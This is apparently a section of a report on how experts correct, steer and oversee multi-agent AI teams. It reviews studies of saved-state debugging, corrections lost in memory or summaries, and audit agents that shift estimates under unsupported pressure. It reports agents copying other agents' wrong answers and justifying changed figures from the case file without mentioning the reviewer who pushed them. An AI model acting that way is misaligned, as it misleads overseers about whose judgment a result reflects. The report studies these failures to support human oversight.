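Rerunning an agent from an earlier point requires a saved state. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for developers that saves each agent's state before every new message. The user can go back to an earlier message, edit it and let the team of five agents resume from there. The user can also pause the team or write to one agent. In one failed run, the team was looking up a baseball player's statistics, but the orchestrator had not told the web-browsing agent to sort the table first. A user could add that step to the orchestrator's message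 and rerun only what came after it.

Returning agents to a saved state doesn't undo everything they have done. AGDebugger can return the browsing agent to the page it was on, but it can't undo what has happened on the website. If an agent has already sent a prescription to the pharmacy, going back to an earlier message won't recall it. *MemTX* (2026) describes software that labels each tool as reversible or irreversible. After a correction, the software lists the reversible actions that someone needs to undo and records the others as permanent. These labels can be wrong. For example, a refund may be reversible only until the payment settles. This is another reason to put approval gates before irreversible steps.

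A good interface can help an expert decide where to step in. In a test of *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), which lets users watch and steer several agents, people found key elements of a trace 38% faster. But the agents still have to act on what the expert tells them. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 165 web tasks by sending the agent a message about 60% of the way through. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and three open-weight models completed 23% to 30%.

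The study tested models from 2025. Some of the failures must be due to the difficulty of the tasks, and the study did not compare these agents with ones that had the full request from the start. Most of the successes came within about 10 actions of the message, so an expert can check soon after a correction whether the agent has taken it into account.

### How a corrected fact can get lost

Suppose the cardiologist writes, "Use last week's kidney test from the other hospital." In this team, one agent collects test results, a second calculates the dose, a third checks for interactions with other drugs, and a fourth writes the plan. The correction could get lost at several points.

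The team's shared memory may keep returning the old result. Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid instead of deleting it, which is useful for audits. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five such systems with an outdated policy and its replacement, then asked an agent to make a decision. Two of the systems returned both policies and ranked the outdated one higher in every scenario. The agents saw the text of each policy but not its date or status, and they took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

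The dosing agent may have finished its calculation before the correction arrived. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, explains that changing a stored fact is easy compared with updating everything derived from it. MemTX tries to make those updates by following the links from a withdrawn fact to the conclusions and summaries that used it. It can't repair a conclusion whose sources weren't recorded.

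The software also has to avoid discarding too much. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a traveler who changes destination. The change invalidates recommendations for the old destination, but a later conversation about trains does not invalidate the itinerary. In the cardiologist's case, the new kidney result changes the dose but not the diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat.

The agent that checks interactions may have its own copy of the old result. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a correction can reach one agent while another keeps a rule derived from the old fact, and that the sender may lack the authority to change the other agent's memory.

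The writing agent may receive the new result but still follow the dosing agent's old message. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 2,667 items that the agents could answer correctly from their own evidence. After seeing another agent's message, the agents changed 297 of their answers (11%) to wrong ones, and the share reached 32% for one combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 changes the researchers examined, the agent had copied the other agent's wrong answer.

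Telling the agents to prioritize evidence did not reduce the problem. Pointing to the exact location of the error helped most, while a general warning helped less. The cardiologist should therefore write "the dose in section 2 uses the old kidney test" rather than just "check the kidney function". Most of the wrong messages came from GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Stronger models sent fewer wrong messages, but the agents that received them still copied some of the errors.

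During a long run, the correction may disappear. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software periodically replaces the conversation with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on a task with three rules, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An instruction such as "don't rely on old kidney tests" is therefore especially easy to lose. The agents could recover most other information by rereading their files, so saving corrections in a file that they read before each stage should help.

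The cardiologist could also be mistaken, for example by entering another patient's result, so the system should keep the old value. In a test in *MoM* (2026), a memory system that kept earlier values recovered the right one after every wrong update, while a version that deleted them never did. The system can keep the old value without showing it to agents. Shen and colleagues built a filter that withholds outdated records when an agent looks something up, provided that the memory system shows which records are outdated or the records clearly conflict.

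### How developers redirect agents

Software developers have more experience redirecting agents than most professionals, and those whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tried to avoid the need for it. Some kept a file of standing instructions for each project or a list of things the agent must never delete. They worked out a plan with the agent, questioned its choices, and split the task into pieces small enough to test separately. When an agent kept misunderstanding during planning, one developer wrote the most important part of the code themselves.

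The developers rarely watched the agents work. They noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. By then, redirecting the agent was often inefficient and unreliable. One developer described having to "sort of stop it and then update my prompt" and start again from the beginning. Correcting finished code was also laborious. The agent might change other parts while fixing one, so the developers had to review everything again.

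They took other shortcuts besides trusting the plan and the tests. They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd, and they trusted the agent when they did not know the subject.

Trusting the plan is especially risky after an expert revises it, because checking only the plan won't show whether the agents followed the revision. One developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence because different models make many of the same errors.

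Much of the planning also works in other fields. An investigator can agree with the agents on which accounts and dates to examine, and a physician can approve a patient's history before the agents suggest diagnoses. Starting over is less practical. A developer can easily throw away code, but a clinic can hardly ask a patient to repeat a long interview, and a bank can't take back a question that has alerted a suspect. It therefore matters more in these fields that experts can return to a saved state and correct the agents during a run.

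The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and newer agents may be easier to redirect. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so watching the agents may matter more in longer runs.

### Intervening without shutting the system down

Herrmann (2025) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people need an option between letting an automated system continue and stopping it completely. Intervenability means they can temporarily change what the system does, after which it returns to normal.

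Herrmann uses automatic brakes in trucks to show how an intervention differs from an emergency stop. The brakes can activate needlessly when a car merges closely in front, so some drivers switch them off and then forget to switch them back on. An intervention button would suspend automatic braking for a set time and signal when it was working again. Stopping a system completely can also require a slow restart, so people may avoid doing it and put up with a bad result.

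Intervening in one case also differs from permanently reconfiguring the system. An investigator who changes an agent's instructions for one unusual customer, and leaves the new instructions in place, could unknowingly affect a colleague's cases.

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels according to the mental effort they take. For a bank investigator, they might be:

1. Put a decision on hold until a missing document arrives.
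2. Change the decision in the current case.
3. Change a threshold or rule for this case only.
4. Try out different thresholds to see how they affect the decision.
5. Change how the agents handle a certain type of case for the next month.
6. Change several connected cases and watch for side effects.

At every level, the system should make clear when the intervention starts and ends, let the user undo its effects, and record what the user did. The records can show when a permanent change is needed. If investigators keep raising the same threshold, for example, the builders should probably change it for everyone.

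Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory, has not tested them, and knows of no system with a complete interface of this kind. The emphasis on temporary changes also suits rules better than facts, because an exception for one customer should expire but a corrected kidney result should stay in place.

### Do agents give in to a reviewer's opinion?

An agent that accepts every correction would be easy to redirect, but it would also accept mistaken ones. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested how agents respond when someone disagrees with them without giving evidence. Each agent played a senior associate on an audit team and estimated a figure in a fictional company's accounts, such as the amount to set aside for customers who won't pay. In one case, the company's management recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million.

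After the agent gave its estimate, someone told it that the figure was too high or too low and asked it to reconsider. That person was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). The test covered eight models, some with different amounts of reasoning, which made 12 settings in total. It collected 9,050 responses to follow-up messages.

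The table shows the average change in the estimate for five of the settings, as a percentage of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's. The first number in each cell is the change after "too high", and the second is the change after "too low".

| Model | Partner | Colleague | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 / +8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
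| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | −52 / +39 | −17 / +29 | −45 / +43 | 0 / +2 |

With a gap of $1.1 million, a 20% change is $220,000. The partner's opinion changed estimates significantly in 9 of the 12 settings, and the colleague's and outside reviewer's opinions each did so in 7. The agents mostly resisted the CFO, who had an interest in the result. The GPT-6 models and Opus rarely moved their estimates except toward the higher, more cautious figure, so a reviewer who only asks whether an estimate is too low would tend to push it up.

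Wang also had the partner hint at a promotion and the CFO hint at a job. On average, these hints reduced the movement by 5.8% of the gap compared with an irrelevant remark of similar length. Both hints contained praise, which may explain some of the reduction. The agents also became much more likely to describe the offer as a threat to their independence.

The agents did respond to evidence. In 11 of the 12 settings, they gave significantly lower first estimates when management's explanation came with supporting documents. The experiment had no correct answers, so it measured how far the agents changed their estimates but not whether they became less accurate. It also used one fictional client, included a single challenge each time, and had no human auditors for comparison.

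When the agents changed an estimate after an objection, they usually justified the new figure from the case materials and did not mention the person who had objected. Someone reading the file later might mistake the agreement between the partner and the agent for two independent judgments, when the agent had only adopted the partner's opinion.

An agent should change its reported findings in response to evidence, but a person with legitimate authority can decide what the team does next. Suppose the partner decides to accept $1.5 million without giving a reason. The agent should use that figure in the file, but also record that its own estimate is still $1.95 million and that it received no new evidence. If the partner supplies a signed agreement that reduces the likely losses, the agent should estimate again. If the partner orders the agent to stop, it should do so without waiting for evidence,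 because it could do serious harm in the meantime.

Wang suggests logging every challenge in full and telling agents to treat an unsupported challenge as a request for evidence. The experiment did not test that instruction.

### Requiring evidence for an override

Organizations could also ask reviewers for evidence before their changes take effect. Ali (2026) tested such a rule in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, using AI models as both the agents and the reviewers. In one task, an agent was given seven sets of public projects and had to pick the one with the greatest public benefit among those that stayed within a budget and served enough people from a protected group.

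Ali compared two rules using the same reviews. The first, broad override, always replaced the agent's choice with the reviewer's recommendation. The second, the evidence gate, did so only if the reviewer correctly showed that the agent's choice broke a requirement and that the recommendation did not.

The gate prevents reviewers from overturning correct choices, but also from improving choices that meet the requirements but aren't the best. Under broad override, each of the two models replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones in a similar task about choosing policies. In the public-projects task, when the agent's choice was acceptable but not the best, the gate lowered the share of cases that ended with the best option by 51 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other.

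The overall result therefore depends on which kinds of mistakes the agents make. When the agents made their own choices in the policy task, the gate raised the share of best choices by 6.3 points with Qwen3-8B and lowered it by 2.1 points with Mistral-Small-24B, though the drop could be due to chance. The share of choices that met the requirement rose by 7.3 points with Qwen3-8B and by 1.0 point with Mistral-Small-24B.

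Ali also let the reviewers keep, replace or escalate a proposal. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals but also 19 of the 48 that broke the requirement, while Mistral replaced every correct proposal. Neither model escalated any, so offering that option does not ensure that a reviewer will use it.

The experiment bears on human experts only by analogy, and both models are small. Human reviewers also introduce errors into sound work, and an evidence gate could reduce this where the software can check a rule, such as a maximum dose. But experts often rely on knowledge they can't prove from the file. The university's security analysts, for example, knew that students often used a service the Companion flagged as suspicious. A strict gate might have blocked many of their corrections. An organization could instead let experts override the agents on judgment but require a written reason, and ask for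 a second opinion when a mistake would be serious.

### Who settles a dispute

When an expert and the agents disagree, the expert should normally decide, because the agents can't be held responsible for the result. The agents' objection should stay in the file for later reviewers. Ali suggests letting reviewers correct clear violations on their own and sending more discretionary changes to another vote or a human, but has not tested this. Sending every disagreement to a second expert would be expensive, so a second review makes most sense where the possible harm is large.

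Two experts may also give the agents conflicting instructions. Some epilepsy medicines weaken blood thinners, so a cardiologist might want to replace a patient's epilepsy medicine while a neurologist wants to keep it because it prevents seizures. The drugs' official information may settle a disagreement about whether they interact. But more evidence may not help if the experts agree on the facts and weigh the risks differently. The physician responsible for the patient's overall care then has to decide with the patient.

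The organization should name the person who decides between conflicting instructions before a dispute arises. Otherwise, the agents might follow whichever instruction came last. Herrmann gives management the task of setting rules for who may intervene and under which conditions, and of making sure that other people affected by an intervention know about it. Until someone decides, the agents can put the disputed prescription on hold and continue with the rest of the plan.

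When experts disagree, they should check an agent's reasons before using it as a tiebreaker. In half of Wang's settings, the partner's unsupported opinion moved the estimate significantly more than a colleague's did. An agent that agrees with the senior physician may only be repeating what that physician told it.
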